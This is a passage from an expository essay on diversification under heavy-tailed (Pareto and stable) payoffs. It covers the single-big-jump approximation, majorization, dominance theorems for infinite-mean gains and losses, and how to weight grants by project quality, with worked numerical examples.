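- As α approaches 0, the largest payoff becomes practically the whole total, a case that Darling studied in 1952.

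Nguyen's theorem covers the cases in between, where the largest project's share of the total tends to be higher when α is smaller. Nguyen was studying mobile networks, where a phone has to pick out the strongest signal from the sum of all the others. The formula for the limit also gives the average share, which is higher than the reciprocal of the average ratio of the total to the largest return.

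| Tail exponent α | Total divided by largest payoff, on average | Largest payoff's share, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22% |

Chen and Wang report exponents (α) of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents, so in a long record of such losses one incident would typically account for about half the damage. At α = 1.5, by contrast, the best of a hundred grants typically accounts for around 7% of the total, and the best of ten thousand for around 1.5%.

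Suppose a fund has made a hundred grants and one of them produced 60% of all the value. If α is about 0.5, a hundred grants with the same distribution of returns would produce a similar record by chance. Critics who say the other 99 grants were wasted and supporters who credit the staff with an eye for winners are therefore both reading too much into the result. The staff may be good at choosing, but the size of the best grant is poor evidence for it.

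Comparing two funds is just as unreliable. If two equally skilled funds each make a hundred equal grants from the same pool of projects, with α = 0.5, one fund's total will be at least ten times the other's about 39% of the time. A donor who moved money to the better performer would mostly be rewarding luck.

Birkner and Yuan (2021), in *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables*, cite a result by Armendáriz and Loulakis that when the total is very large, the payoffs other than the largest behave like independent draws from the original distribution. So if all projects come from the same distribution, the rest of a famous fund's portfolio should look much like the portfolio of a fund that never had a hit. An evaluator who drops the best grant as an outlier gets a fair picture of the typical grant, but at α = 0.5 also discards about 63% of the portfolio's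 total value on average.

### How far out the rule starts to hold

The formula for large totals holds in the limit as the threshold grows and the number of projects stays fixed. Hyung and de Vries give the same caveat. At any actual threshold, the other projects also contribute to the total, and the formula ignores their contribution.

When the mean is finite, the rule can be corrected by subtracting the expected total. Goldie and Klüppelberg report that, for large n, the corrected rule works for any excess over the expected total that is larger than a fixed multiple of n. For a hundred equal grants at α = 2, where the mean payoff is 2 per dollar, the uncorrected rule gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of averaging more than 10 per dollar. Subtracting the expected 2 from the 10 raises the estimate to about 1 in 6,400.

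At α = 1 there is no finite mean to subtract, so the relevant quantity is the capped mean, which is the mean payoff when every payoff above x counts only as x. For Pareto payoffs with α = 1 and a minimum of 1, the capped mean is 1 + ln x, which keeps growing as x rises. The problem is nearly as bad when α is just above 1. At α = 1.1 the mean is 11, but capping payoffs at 1,000 lowers it to about 6.

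Birkner and Yuan worked out the case α = 1. Here the rule that the sum exceeds x about as often as one of the payoffs does holds only when x is far above n times the capped mean, which for Pareto payoffs means far above n·log n. At levels of the same order as n·log n, the ordinary projects' contribution has to be included, so the sum exceeds n times the capped mean plus x about as often as one of the payoffs exceeds x. The sum is almost certain to exceed any level far below n·log n.

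For a hundred equal grants at α = 1, the factor in the table is 1, so the rule gives the fund a 10% chance of returning more than 10 per dollar, the same as a single project. The actual chance is about 23%, because the payoffs must total more than 1,000 and ordinary projects typically supply around 650 of that. For a return above 100 per dollar, the rule gives 1% and the actual chance is about 1.1%.

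When α is well below 1, the rule becomes accurate much sooner. At α = 0.5, it gives a 53% chance that a hundred grants return more than 350 per dollar, and the actual chance is about 50%.

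## Why spreading makes extreme totals likelier when the mean is infinite

The formula for large totals is an approximation and may be inaccurate at ordinary levels. The theorems in this section are exact and hold at every level. In them, "the total is larger" means first-order stochastic dominance, and it applies to both gains and losses.

### Putting splits in order

Suppose the fund divides its $10 million among four projects in one of three ways:

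- a concentrated split of $7 million, $1 million, $1 million and $1 million
- a graded split of $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million
- an even split of $2.5 million each

Majorization formalizes the ranking of splits from most to least concentrated. To compare two splits with the same overall total, we list each split's grants from smallest to largest and keep a running total. One split majorizes the other if none of its running totals is higher than the other's corresponding total. After one, two and three grants, the running totals are $1 million, $2 million and $3 million for the concentrated split, $1 million, $3 million and $6 million for the graded split, and $2.5 million, $5 million and $7.5 million for the even split. The concentrated split therefore majorizes the graded one, which majorizes the even one.

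Equivalently, one split majorizes another exactly when the fund can get from the first to the second by a finite number of transfers, each from a larger grant to a smaller one without widening the gap between those two grants. Moving $2 million from the $7 million grant to one of the small ones and $1 million to another turns the concentrated split into the graded one. Two more transfers make all the grants equal.

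Majorization does not rank every pair of splits. Suppose $10 million is divided among three projects, either as two grants of $5 million with nothing for the third project, or as one grant of $9 million and two of $0.5 million. The three-way split is more even by its smallest grant, which is $0.5 million rather than zero. The two-way split is more even by the sum of its two smallest grants, which is $5 million rather than $1 million. Neither split majorizes the other, so theorems based on majorization do not apply to the pair.

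### Stable payoffs

Rustam Ibragimov proved the first general result in his 2005 dissertation at Yale. According to Chen, Embrechts and Wang, he showed that for independent, positive stable payoffs with infinite mean, a more equal split makes the total larger.

By the rule for adding scales, if the payoffs start at zero, the total per dollar has the same distribution as a single payoff multiplied by

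(w_1^α + w_2^α + … + w_n^α)^(1/α).

When α is below 1, an extra dollar raises w^α more in a small grant than in a large one. Moving money from a larger grant to a smaller one therefore raises the sum of w^α across grants, which increases every quantile of the total by the same factor. At α = 0.5, every quantile is 3.2 times its single-grant value under the concentrated split, 3.8 times under the graded split and 4 times under the even split.

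For stable payoffs, we can also use the multiplier to rank the pair that we couldn't rank by majorization, but the order depends on α. At α = 0.8, the multiplier is 1.19 for the two $5 million grants and 1.13 for the $9 million grant with two small ones. At α = 0.3, the multipliers are 5.0 and 6.9, so the order reverses. A funder who knows only that α is below 1 can't tell which of these splits gives the larger total, but can rank any two splits if one majorizes the other.

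### Any split of Pareto payoffs against a single project

The scale rule describes Pareto payoffs only approximately. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved that when independent Pareto payoffs share the same α, at 1 or below, any weighted average of them is at least as likely as a single payoff to exceed any given level. The proof for two projects is short.

Take two independent projects with α = 1, so that each pays more than x with probability 1/x and never pays less than 1. With equal weights, the average exceeds x whenever either project pays more than 2x − 1, because the other adds at least 1. The chance that at least one of them does so is

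2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

Cross-multiplying to compare this with 1/x gives 4x² − 3x on the left side and 4x² − 4x + 1 on the right. The left side is larger by x − 1, which is positive for every x above 1, so the average is more likely than a single project to exceed any such x.

The argument for unequal weights, w and 1 − w, counts the same events in a different order. The project with weight w lifts the total above x on its own if it pays more than (x − 1 + w)/w, which happens with probability w/(x − 1 + w). If it doesn't, the other project does so with a probability of at least (1 − w)/(x − w), which is greater than (1 − w)/x. The total chance is therefore greater than

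w/(x − 1 + w) + (x − 1)/(x − 1 + w) × (1 − w)/x,

and this expression simplifies to exactly 1/x.

For more than two projects, the proof adds them one at a time. The weighted average of the first n − 1 is larger than a single project, so the same comparison works when the last one is added.

To cover α below 1, Chen, Embrechts and Wang use the fact that a Pareto payoff with exponent α is a payoff with exponent 1 raised to the power 1/α. At α = 0.5, this means squaring the payoff. If two payoffs with exponent 1 are 1 and 9, their average is 5, whose square is 25, but the average of their squares is 41. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so if averaging makes large payoffs likelier at α = 1, it also does so at α = 0.5. The same argument works for any increasing function that curves upwards, which extends the theorem to a family they call super-Pareto. This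 family includes the generalized Pareto distributions that insurers use, when ξ is 1 or more.

### The exact chance for two projects

The proof gives only a lower bound. The exact chance comes from adding up, over every amount y that one project might pay, the probability that the other pays more than 2x − y. For α = 1, that calculation gives

P(average of two > x) = 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²).

The first term is the chance for a single project, and the second is what splitting adds to it. At x = 10 the second term is ln(19)/200, or about 1.5%, so the chance is 11.5% for the split and 10% for one project. About 10.2 points of the 11.5 come from cases where at least one project pays more than 19. The other 1.2 points come from cases where neither does but the two payoffs together are large enough, such as 8 and 13.

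At α = 0.5, the same calculation gives √(2x − 1)/x, compared with 1/√x for a single project. Chen, Embrechts and Wang note that Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann had already worked out this case in a 2002 paper. The table also includes α = 2, where the mean is finite.

| Level per dollar | α = 0.5, one project | α = 0.5, two | α = 1, one project | α = 1, two | α = 2, one project | α = 2, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
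| 2 | 71% | 87% | 50% | 64% | 25% | 28% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 10% | 11.5% | 1% | 0.62% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 1% | 1.03% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

At α = 1, splitting the money equally between two grants barely raises the chance of an enormous total. At α = 0.5, the chance is about 1.41 times that of a single grant at high totals, which matches the single-big-jump approximation for two equal grants.

### Every step towards equality

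The theorem of Chen, Embrechts and Wang compares a split with a single project. It doesn't rank the concentrated split against the graded one, a question they described as beyond their techniques. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) answered it in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*. Suppose payoffs are independent and Pareto with a common α of 1 or less, and one split majorizes another. Unless the two splits differ only in the order of the grants, the total from the more equal one is likelier to exceed every level that is neither certain nor impossible to exceed.

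Transfers simplify the proof because each one changes only two grants. Chen, Hu and colleagues first take two projects that share a fixed amount and write the chance that their total exceeds x as a function of the smaller share. By differentiating, they show that this chance rises until the shares are equal. The other projects' returns are unchanged and independent of these two, so adding them to the totals before and after a transfer preserves the ranking. Since a series of transfers connects any two splits that majorization can rank, the theorem follows.

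For equal grants, the result means that adding a project always raises the chance of a large total in this model, however many are already funded. At α = 1, the chance of returning more than 10 per dollar rises from 10% with one grant to 11.5% with two and about 23% with a hundred.

A weaker version holds when only the tail of the payoffs is Pareto. Suppose P(X > x) = x^(−α) above some level c, with α at 1 or below, and payoffs below c follow any positive distribution. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that, for every level above c, the more equal split is strictly likelier to exceed it. If c is 5, a fund can know that equal grants raise its chance of returning 20 per dollar without modeling the grants that return less than 5, but the power law must hold exactly above 5.

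### Projects that usually pay nothing

In the Pareto model every project pays at least 1 per dollar, which is a poor description of research. A better model gives each project some chance of success and a Pareto payoff if it succeeds. Chen, Hu and colleagues call the success a triggering event. They show that every step towards equality still makes the total larger if all projects have the same chance of success and the payoff sizes are independent of the successes and of each other. The successes may depend on each other in any way.

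Suppose each project has a 10% chance of success and the successes are independent. A single project exceeds 10 with probability 0.1 × 10%, or 1%, at α = 1. With two equal grants there are two ways to exceed 10:

- Both projects succeed, with probability 1%, and their average exceeds 10 with probability 11.5%.
- Exactly one succeeds, with probability 18%, and it must pay more than 20 because it received half the money, which has probability 5%.

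The total chance is 1.015%, so splitting adds very little. At α = 0.5, splitting raises the chance from 3.2% to 4.5%. The chance of any payoff rises from 10% to 19% in both cases.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang also allow projects to have different chances of success. They compare the total with that of a single project whose chance of success is the weighted average of the others'. If a fund gives half its money to a project with a 2% chance and half to one with an 18% chance, the total is larger than that of one project with a 10% chance. It may not be larger than that of the 18% project, so the theorem doesn't justify funding a weak project for the sake of variety.

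### Why the mean has to be infinite

When the mean is finite, one split can dominate another only if their totals have identical distributions. For positive payoffs, the mean is the area under the curve of P(X > x) against x, and if two different curves have the same finite area, neither can lie above the other everywhere.

When the mean is finite, two splits with different weights can have identical distributions only if the payoffs are not random. If the variance is also finite, this follows because the variance of the total is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller for a more equal split. When α is between 1 and 2 the variance is infinite, so Chen, Hu and colleagues replace the square of the payoff with √(x² + 1). This function also curves upwards but grows no faster than x, so its average is finite and is smaller for the more equal split. When the mean is infinite,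 both areas are infinite, so one curve can lie above the other all the way without contradiction.

When the mean is finite, the average of two projects is likelier than one project to exceed levels up to some threshold, and less likely to exceed levels above it. The threshold is about 2.6 at α = 2 and about 30 at α = 1.1. At α = 1.1, a funder who wants the best chance of returning 10 per dollar should therefore choose two projects over one, just as in the infinite-mean case. Although the theorem's conclusion changes abruptly at α = 1, the effect of spreading on the chance of reaching any particular target changes gradually with α.

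Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, shows that the first part of this pattern holds for any independent positive payoffs, since splitting them never lowers the chance of exceeding sufficiently small levels. The dominance theorems describe payoffs for which this is true at every level.

### Payoffs that can fall as far as they rise

When symmetric stable payoffs have α below 1, splitting an investment across projects widens the distribution on both sides of the median. At α = 0.5, splitting evenly across four projects instead of choosing one moves the upper quartile from a $1 million gain to a $4 million gain and the lower quartile from a $1 million loss to a $4 million loss. The split total does not tend to be larger or smaller than the total from one project.

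Ibragimov published the symmetric case in 2009, for payoffs that are sums of symmetric stable variables with various exponents below 1. Ibragimov and Walden state it with an intermediate step in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (2007). Any split with at least two grants is more likely than a single project to exceed a given positive level, and at least as likely to do so as a particular two-project portfolio, which is 70/30 for the concentrated split and 50/50 for the graded one.

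The important condition is that the heavy tail lies on one side; the payoffs need not be positive. A grant that achieves nothing loses its whole cost, but subtracting 1 per dollar from every project shifts every total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Random losses can change the ranking. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* studies totals that build up over time through independent random jumps (Lévy processes). If the small jumps add up to a finite amount, an even split can have the larger total at every time horizon only when there are no downward jumps. Among symmetric processes without a normal component, only the Cauchy process satisfies this ordering, and splitting does not change its distribution.

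### Payoffs with a ceiling

Any ceiling on payoffs makes the mean finite, so dominance no longer holds at every level. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that it still holds up to a calculable level.

If no project can pay more than c per dollar, a project with weight w that reaches this ceiling adds c × w to the total. One project at its ceiling is therefore enough to push the total past any level below c times the smallest weight. The chance of exceeding such a level is the same as it would be without a ceiling, so the dominance theorem applies at these levels.

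With a ceiling of a million per dollar, the even split is therefore at least as likely as the graded split to exceed any level up to 100,000 per dollar. By the same argument, a hundred equal grants are at least as likely as a single grant to exceed any level up to 10,000 per dollar, which is a wide enough range for most funders.

Above such levels the ranking can reverse abruptly. With α = 0.5 and payoffs capped at a million, the average payoff of two equal grants is more likely than the payoff of a single grant to exceed any level up to 500,000. But the average exceeds 600,000 only if both projects pay at least 200,000, so this happens less than once in 200,000 tries. A single grant pays more than 600,000 about once in 775 tries.

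Ibragimov and Walden had reached a similar conclusion for symmetric payoffs by a cruder argument. A ceiling c can affect the comparison only if at least one of the n projects reaches it, and the chance of that is at most n × P(X > c). If this is smaller than the amount by which splitting raises the chance of exceeding the target, splitting still raises that chance under the ceiling. So for any number of projects and any target, the spread portfolio remains likelier to exceed the target if the ceiling is high enough.

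For Pareto payoffs with α = 0.5 and a target of 10 per dollar, this argument requires a ceiling that rises from about 280 for two projects to 7,000 for ten and 700,000 for a hundred. The more precise argument from the smallest weight requires ceilings of only 20, 100 and 1,000, so the first figures are far higher than necessary.

If the ceiling and target are fixed, diversification works as usual once there are enough projects. With α = 0.5 and a ceiling of a million, a fund that could make a million equal grants would almost certainly return close to the mean of 1,999 per dollar. It would almost always return more than 1,000 per dollar, which a single grant does 3% of the time, and almost never more than 10,000, which a single grant does 1% of the time. Ibragimov and Walden show that, for an investor who dislikes large losses, adding risks first makes the portfolio worse and then, once there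 are enough of them, better. The number needed depends on the ceiling and on how extreme a loss the investor worries about.

### Projects that differ: one basket chosen at random

The projects so far have all had the same distribution, so any one of them could serve as the benchmark for a diversified fund. When the distributions differ, the choice of benchmark matters. Vincent uses a lottery that puts the whole budget into one project, chosen with probabilities equal to the fund's weights. For example, a fund that gives 70% to project A and 30% to project B is compared with one that gives everything to A with probability 70% and everything to B with probability 30%.

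His "one-basket theorem" gives conditions under which the split has a larger total than the lottery. The main condition is that a project given only a share s of the budget must keep at least a fraction s of its chance of lifting the total above x. With half the money, for instance, it must keep at least half its chance. The theorem requires this for every project, at each share below the whole budget that the project and any group of the others hold together.

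A payoff meets the condition for all shares exactly when x × P(X > x) never falls as x rises. For a Pareto payoff this product is x^(1−α) for x above 1, which never falls if α is 1 or less. The theorem therefore covers independent Pareto payoffs with different exponents and minimum sizes, provided every exponent is at most 1.

Suppose one project has α = 0.5, another has α = 1, and the fund gives each half its money. The chance of returning more than 10 per dollar is about 29%. If the fund instead put everything into one of the two projects at random, the chance would be 21%, the average of 32% and 10%. Splitting is worse at this level if the fund knows which project has the heavier tail, because putting everything into that one gives a 32% chance.

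Chen, Hu and colleagues found the same limit in a different way. When exponents differ, they can prove that transfers towards equality make the total larger if the smaller grants go to the projects with the smaller exponents, so that each transfer moves money towards a heavier tail. They simulated the opposite arrangement, with exponents of 0.15 and 0.75 and the larger grant going to the project with the heavier tail. The more equal split did not appear to dominate, but they have no proof of this.

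### Why the tail alone does not decide

An infinite mean is necessary for these results but not sufficient. Vincent's counterexample is a payoff with P(X > x) = 1/(x·ln x) for x above about 2.7. The area under this curve is infinite, so the mean is too. But x × P(X > x) equals 1/ln x, which falls as x rises, so the payoff doesn't meet the condition of the one-basket theorem. The theorem's conclusion also fails. For very high levels, because of the single big jump, the average of two such payoffs has a chance of 2 × P(X > 2x), or 1/(x·ln 2x), of exceeding x. At a level of one million, this is about 5% lower than the chance for one payoff.

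The shape of the distribution away from the tail also matters, especially when payoffs can take only certain values. Suppose a project's payoff follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, rounded down to a whole number. A single project exceeds 1.9 half the time, because it only has to pay 2. With a 10/90 split between two projects, the total is exactly 1.9 when the larger grant pays 2 and the smaller pays 1. Vincent calculates that the total exceeds 1.9 with probability 61/132, or 46%, which is less than the chance for a single project. With equal grants, the average is at least as likely as a single project to exceed any given amount, however many projects there are. But adding a project can still lower the chance of exceeding a particular amount. The average of three exceeds 1.25 with probability 87.5%, and the average of four does so with probability 85.4%.

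The St. Petersburg game, which pays 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, behaves the same way. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that splitting the same total stake equally across twice as many games never lowers the chance of reaching any given total payoff. Going from one game to three can lower that chance. A single game pays at least 8 with probability 25%, while the average of three games is at least 8 with probability 23.8%.

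*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* gives exact conditions for payoffs that arrive as random jumps over time. Suppose jumps larger than x arrive at rate R(x) per year. If the budget is split between two independent projects with weights w and 1 − w, jumps that add more than x to the total arrive at rate R(x/w) + R(x/(1 − w)). If there are no downward jumps, the split is at least as likely as a single project to exceed any given total, at every time horizon, exactly when this combined rate is at least R(x) for all weights and all x.

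A stronger condition is needed for every step towards equality to enlarge the total at every horizon. The rate of jumps above 1/u must be a concave function of u, meaning its curve never bends upwards. For a power law this function is u^α, which is concave exactly when α is 1 or less. Some payoffs satisfy the weaker condition but not the stronger one. This disproves a conjecture by Chen, Hu and colleagues that if splitting beats a single project, every step towards equality also enlarges the total.

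The conditions depend on the rates of jumps of every size, and the paper proves that a condition on the tail alone can't replace them. For any payoff that obeys the single-project theorem and has a subexponential tail, there is another payoff that has practically the same chance of very large values but violates dominance for some split at some horizon. Estimating α from the largest recorded outcomes is therefore not enough to establish dominance at every level. This matters less for very large totals, because the single big jump formula depends only on the tail.

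Whether splitting gives the larger total can also depend on the time horizon. The paper constructs a process with whole-number jumps in which splitting between two projects fails to give the larger total at a horizon of 0.1, whatever the weights. For any fixed pair of weights, it succeeds at all sufficiently long horizons. Two evaluators who judged the same portfolio after different lengths of time could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether splitting had made the total larger.

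## Setting weights for gains and for losses

The dominance theorems rank splits by how likely they are to produce a large total. The best split depends on whether the heavy tail consists of gains or losses, whether the mean is finite, and sometimes a funder's attitude to risk. The table gives the best split among independent projects with the same distribution, when value is proportional to money.

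| | Finite mean | Infinite mean (Pareto, α of 1 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Risk-averse: equal split. Risk-neutral: any split. Risk-seeking: one project. | Equal split, for anyone who prefers more to less |
| Losses | Risk-averse: equal split. Risk-neutral: any split. Risk-seeking: one risk. | One risk, for anyone who prefers to lose less |

### Finite means: the attitude to risk decides

When the mean is finite, a funder who maximises expected utility prefers more equal splits in every case if and only if the funder is risk-averse. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove this with a project that has only two outcomes. Suppose a $10 million grant to one project returns either nothing or $40 million, with equal chances. Two grants of $5 million to independent projects of this kind return nothing with probability 25%, $20 million with probability 50% and $40 million with probability 25%. This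 is the same as a 50% chance of getting $20 million and a 50% chance of getting the original coin toss. Splitting is therefore better exactly when the funder would rather have $20 million for certain than toss a coin for $40 million, which is what risk aversion means. A risk-neutral funder doesn't care, and a risk-seeking one puts everything on one project.

A funder who wants to reach a threshold fits none of these attitudes. If the funder needs at least $30 million, backing one project gives a 50% chance of reaching it, and splitting the money between two gives 25%. If $15 million is enough, the chances are 50% with one project and 75% with two. Spreading pulls the total towards the average return of $20 million, which helps with targets below the average and hurts with targets well above it.

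Equal weights are not always best when projects differ, but Vincent shows a weaker result for projects with finite means. A risk-averse funder prefers any split of the budget to a lottery that puts all of it into one project, chosen with probabilities equal to the split's weights. For any given set of project outcomes, the split pays exactly what the lottery pays on average, so the lottery only adds randomness.

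### Infinite-mean gains: everyone spreads

With independent Pareto gains at α of 1 or less, an equal split has the best chance of exceeding any given level, so a cautious funder, a gambler and a funder trying to reach a threshold all choose it. Some funders need a further rule to justify the choice, such as a risk-neutral funder, for whom every split has the same infinite expected value. Chen and Wang propose comparing two options quantile by quantile and adding up the differences in utility, an idea they take from economic models of saving over an infinite future. The equal split is better at every quantile, so the sum favours it even when both expected utilities are infinite.

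The equal split remains best if the funder also pays a cost that depends on the weights, as long as a more concentrated split never costs less. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove this both for a fixed budget and for a funder who can choose how much to spend. The condition is hard for grantmakers to meet, because fewer, larger grants take less staff time and so cost less.

Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that their result explains why venture capital firms, which are not obviously risk-averse, invest in many startups. The explanation requires startup returns to have α of 1 or less. It is not the only possible explanation, since a firm with a modest target would also spread its money if α were somewhat above 1.

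### Infinite-mean losses: nobody spreads

For independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, the same ranking favours holding a single risk. Chen and Wang describe a market model in which each insurer starts with one such risk and can trade with the others. In equilibrium, insurers may swap whole risks, but none holds a mixture. If the losses have finite means and the insurers judge risk by expected shortfall, they share the risks in proportion to what each started with. They also diversify when each loss has an upper limit.

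Tossing a coin to decide who pays a loss can be better than sharing it. Vincent compares two contracts between an insurer and a reinsurer, a company that takes over part of an insurer's losses. Under one contract, each company pays half of a loss, and under the other, a coin toss decides which company pays all of it. If the loss is Pareto with α = 0.5, each company has a 7.1% chance of paying more than 100 when they share and a 5% chance when they toss. For any other amount, the chance of paying more is also no higher with the coin toss. With gains, both companies would prefer to share.

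A funder whose projects could cause very large harm is in the insurer's position, so the advice to spread funding doesn't apply to that part of the portfolio.

### "Payoffs are heavy-tailed, so make fewer bets"

When a fund can't tell projects apart, a heavy tail doesn't justify making a few large bets, even if a few projects produce nearly all the value. A risk-averse funder with Pareto gains should split its money equally among them at every α. A risk-neutral funder has no reason to concentrate, and has a reason to spread when α is below 1.

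Heavier tails make concentration less valuable to a threshold-seeking funder, even though the inference from heavy tails to concentration is most plausible in this case. By the single-big-jump formula, spreading lowers the chance of a very large total when α is above 1, so one big bet is best. When α is below 1, the mean is infinite and spreading raises that chance, so the fund should make as many bets as it can.

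Even above α = 1, putting all the money into one project is best only if the target return is high enough. At α = 1.1, a funder aiming for a twentyfold return should still prefer two projects to one.

### When some projects are better than others

A more serious argument for fewer bets is that the fund can tell good projects from bad ones. Suppose project i pays q_i·X_i per dollar, where the X_i are independent and have the same distribution. The factor q_i measures quality, so a project with q = 2 pays twice as much as one with q = 1 for the same value of X. Hyung and de Vries report roughly this pattern for shares, finding that most have the same tail exponent but considerably different scales.

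The single-big-jump formula then becomes

P(total > x) ≈ P(X > x) × [(q_1·w_1)^α + … + (q_n·w_n)^α].

The threshold-seeking funder chooses the weights that make the bracket as large as possible. When α is below 1, each term rises ever more slowly as its weight grows, so the best split equalises what one more dollar adds in each project. That amount is proportional to q_i^α × w_i^(α−1). Setting it equal across projects gives

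w_i proportional to q_i^(α/(1−α)).

When α is above 1, the same condition gives the worst split, because each term grows at an increasing rate as its weight increases. The funder should therefore put everything into the project with the highest q. When α = 1, the bracket is a weighted average of the qualities, so the funder should again back only the best project.

The next table applies the rule to two projects, one twice as good as the other.

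| Tail exponent α | Money for the better project, per dollar for the other | Chance lost by splitting equally | Chance lost by backing only the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.2% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 512 | 18% | 0.02% |

The losses are relative to the chance of a very large total under the best weights. At α = 0.5 or below, a funder who ignores the difference in quality loses almost nothing, while one who funds only the better project loses a lot. At α = 0.9 the reverse is true, even though the mean is still infinite and an equal split would be best for identical projects.

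The number of other projects also matters. Suppose the fund has $10 million and 100 proposals, one with q = 2 and the rest with q = 1. At α = 0.8, the best proposal should get about $1.4 million and each of the others about $87,000. Compared with this split, dividing the money equally lowers the chance of a very large total by only 2%, while giving everything to the best proposal lowers it by 33%. At α = 0.9, the best proposal should get $8.4 million. An equal split then lowers the chance by 16%, and giving everything to the best proposal lowers it by less than 2%.

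A project can also be better because it is more likely to succeed, with the same payoff if it does. Doubling the chance of success doubles the chance of a huge payoff, while doubling the payoff multiplies that chance by only 2^α. The weights are then proportional to the success probability raised to the power 1/(1 − α), so a project twice as likely to succeed gets 4 times the money at α = 0.5, 32 times at 0.8 and 1,024 times at 0.9.

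### How far to trust the weights

The weighting rule comes from an approximation for very large totals, not from the dominance theorems. If the payoffs follow a stable distribution that starts at zero and has α below 1, the rule is exact and its weights maximise every quantile. For Pareto payoffs, the best weights depend on the target. For example, with two projects of quality 2 and 1, α = 0.5 and a target of 10 per dollar, the exact best share for the better project is 69%, while the rule gives 67%. Splitting the money this way gives about a 53% chance of reaching the target, compared with 45% for the better project alone.

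Closer to α = 1, the approximation can lead to the wrong choice at ordinary targets. At α = 1, it implies putting everything into a project twice as good as the rest. That project returns more than 10 per dollar with probability 20%, but a hundred equal grants to the ordinary projects do so with probability 23%, because their smaller payoffs add up. The approximation is right for a target of 100 per dollar, which the better project exceeds with probability 2% and the hundred grants with probability 1.1%.

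Vincent's one-basket theorem holds at every level, but it doesn't show which choice is better here. In the example with α = 0.5, it guarantees the split a chance of at least 40%, while the better project alone has a 45% chance.

Errors are the larger problem in practice. If the staff overrate a project's quality by 10%, the rule raises its money relative to the others by 10% at α = 0.5, by 46% at 0.8 and by 136% at 0.9. An error in α does even more damage. If one project is twice as good as another, the rule gives it 16 times as much money at α = 0.8 and 512 times as much at 0.9. No plausible grant record would let the staff estimate α closely enough to tell those two values apart.

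A funder who is unsure about quality should replace q^α in the formula with its average over the possible qualities. Suppose one project has quality 1 and another has quality 2, and a reviewer thinks there is a 75% chance that the favourite is the better one. The favourite then gets 1.4 times as much money as the other at α = 0.5, 3.9 times at 0.8 and 21 times at 0.9. If the reviewer were certain, these ratios would be 2, 16 and 512. Doubt about the ranking therefore removes most of the case for extreme weights, though the allocation is still quite concentrated at α = 0.9.

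### Differences that are themselves heavy-tailed

Projects may also differ in their tail exponents. *General framework for a portfolio theory with non-Gaussian risks and non-linear correlations* finds that the asset with the heaviest tail controls the portfolio's largest losses even when all the tails are thinner than a power law. Holding only the asset with the thinnest tail therefore minimises extreme losses. By the same reasoning, a funder who wants power-law gains to exceed a threshold should favour the project with the heaviest tail. With one project at α = 0.5 and another at 0.8, and a target of 1,000 per dollar, the formula puts more than 99.9% of the money into the first. Funders can't observe an individual project's exponent, so this result is useful mainly as a warning that a portfolio's extreme results may depend on a few unusual projects.

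Concentration can also be justified when quality varies enormously and the funder can see it. *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios* (2007) considers an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth and knows how profitable each asset is. If profitability has a power-law tail, the typical ratio between the best asset and the runner-up is about 2.4^(1/α), where α is now the exponent of profitability, not luck. The ratio is 1.6 at α = 2, 2.4 at α = 1 and nearly 6 at α = 0.5. When the gap is large enough, the growth-optimal portfolio holds only the best asset, and the paper finds that this typically happens once α falls below a critical value.

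Heavy-tailed results can thus support opposite policies. If they reflect differences that reviewers could have seen beforehand, they favour a few large grants. If they reflect luck, they favour many grants when α is below 1. When α is above 1, luck favours concentration only for a funder who is seeking risk or trying to exceed a high threshold. A list of past successes doesn't show whether they came from foreseeable differences or from luck. A fund that wants to justify large bets needs evidence that the ratings it recorded before making the grants predicted the results.

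### Heavy tails on both sides

Some projects can produce very large gains or very large harms. If the projects are independent, the single-big-jump formula applies separately to gains and harms, each with its own exponent. The table compares a hundred equal grants with one large grant.

| α for gains | α for losses | Chance of a very large gain (one grant = 1) | Chance of a very large loss (one grant = 1) |
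|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Spreading improves both the gain side and the loss side when only the gains have an infinite mean, and makes both worse when only the losses do. As the number of projects grows, the average moves in the direction of the heavier tail, rising without limit in the first case and falling without limit in the second.

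When gains and losses have the same tail exponent, whether to diversify depends on which extreme the funder cares about more. If both exponents are 0.8, a funder who wants a breakthrough should diversify and one who fears a catastrophe should not. If both are 1.5, the advice to each is reversed.

The table assumes independence, and dependence matters much more here than for one-sided payoffs. For losses alone, *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) derives bounds on extreme Value-at-Risk that hold for any pattern of dependence. The upper and lower bounds meet at α = 1, so how the weights are split makes no difference to extreme losses, however closely the losses move together. Below 1 the bounds swap places, and independent losses, which are the best case above 1, become the worst case.

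When payoffs can be extreme in both directions, diversification may no longer switch from helpful to harmful at α = 1. *Diversification in heavy-tailed portfolios* (Mainik and Embrechts, 2012) shows that infinite means guarantee that diversification is harmful only if extreme gains on some assets don't offset extreme losses on others. If gains do offset losses, diversification can reduce extreme risk, increase it, or do either depending on the weights.

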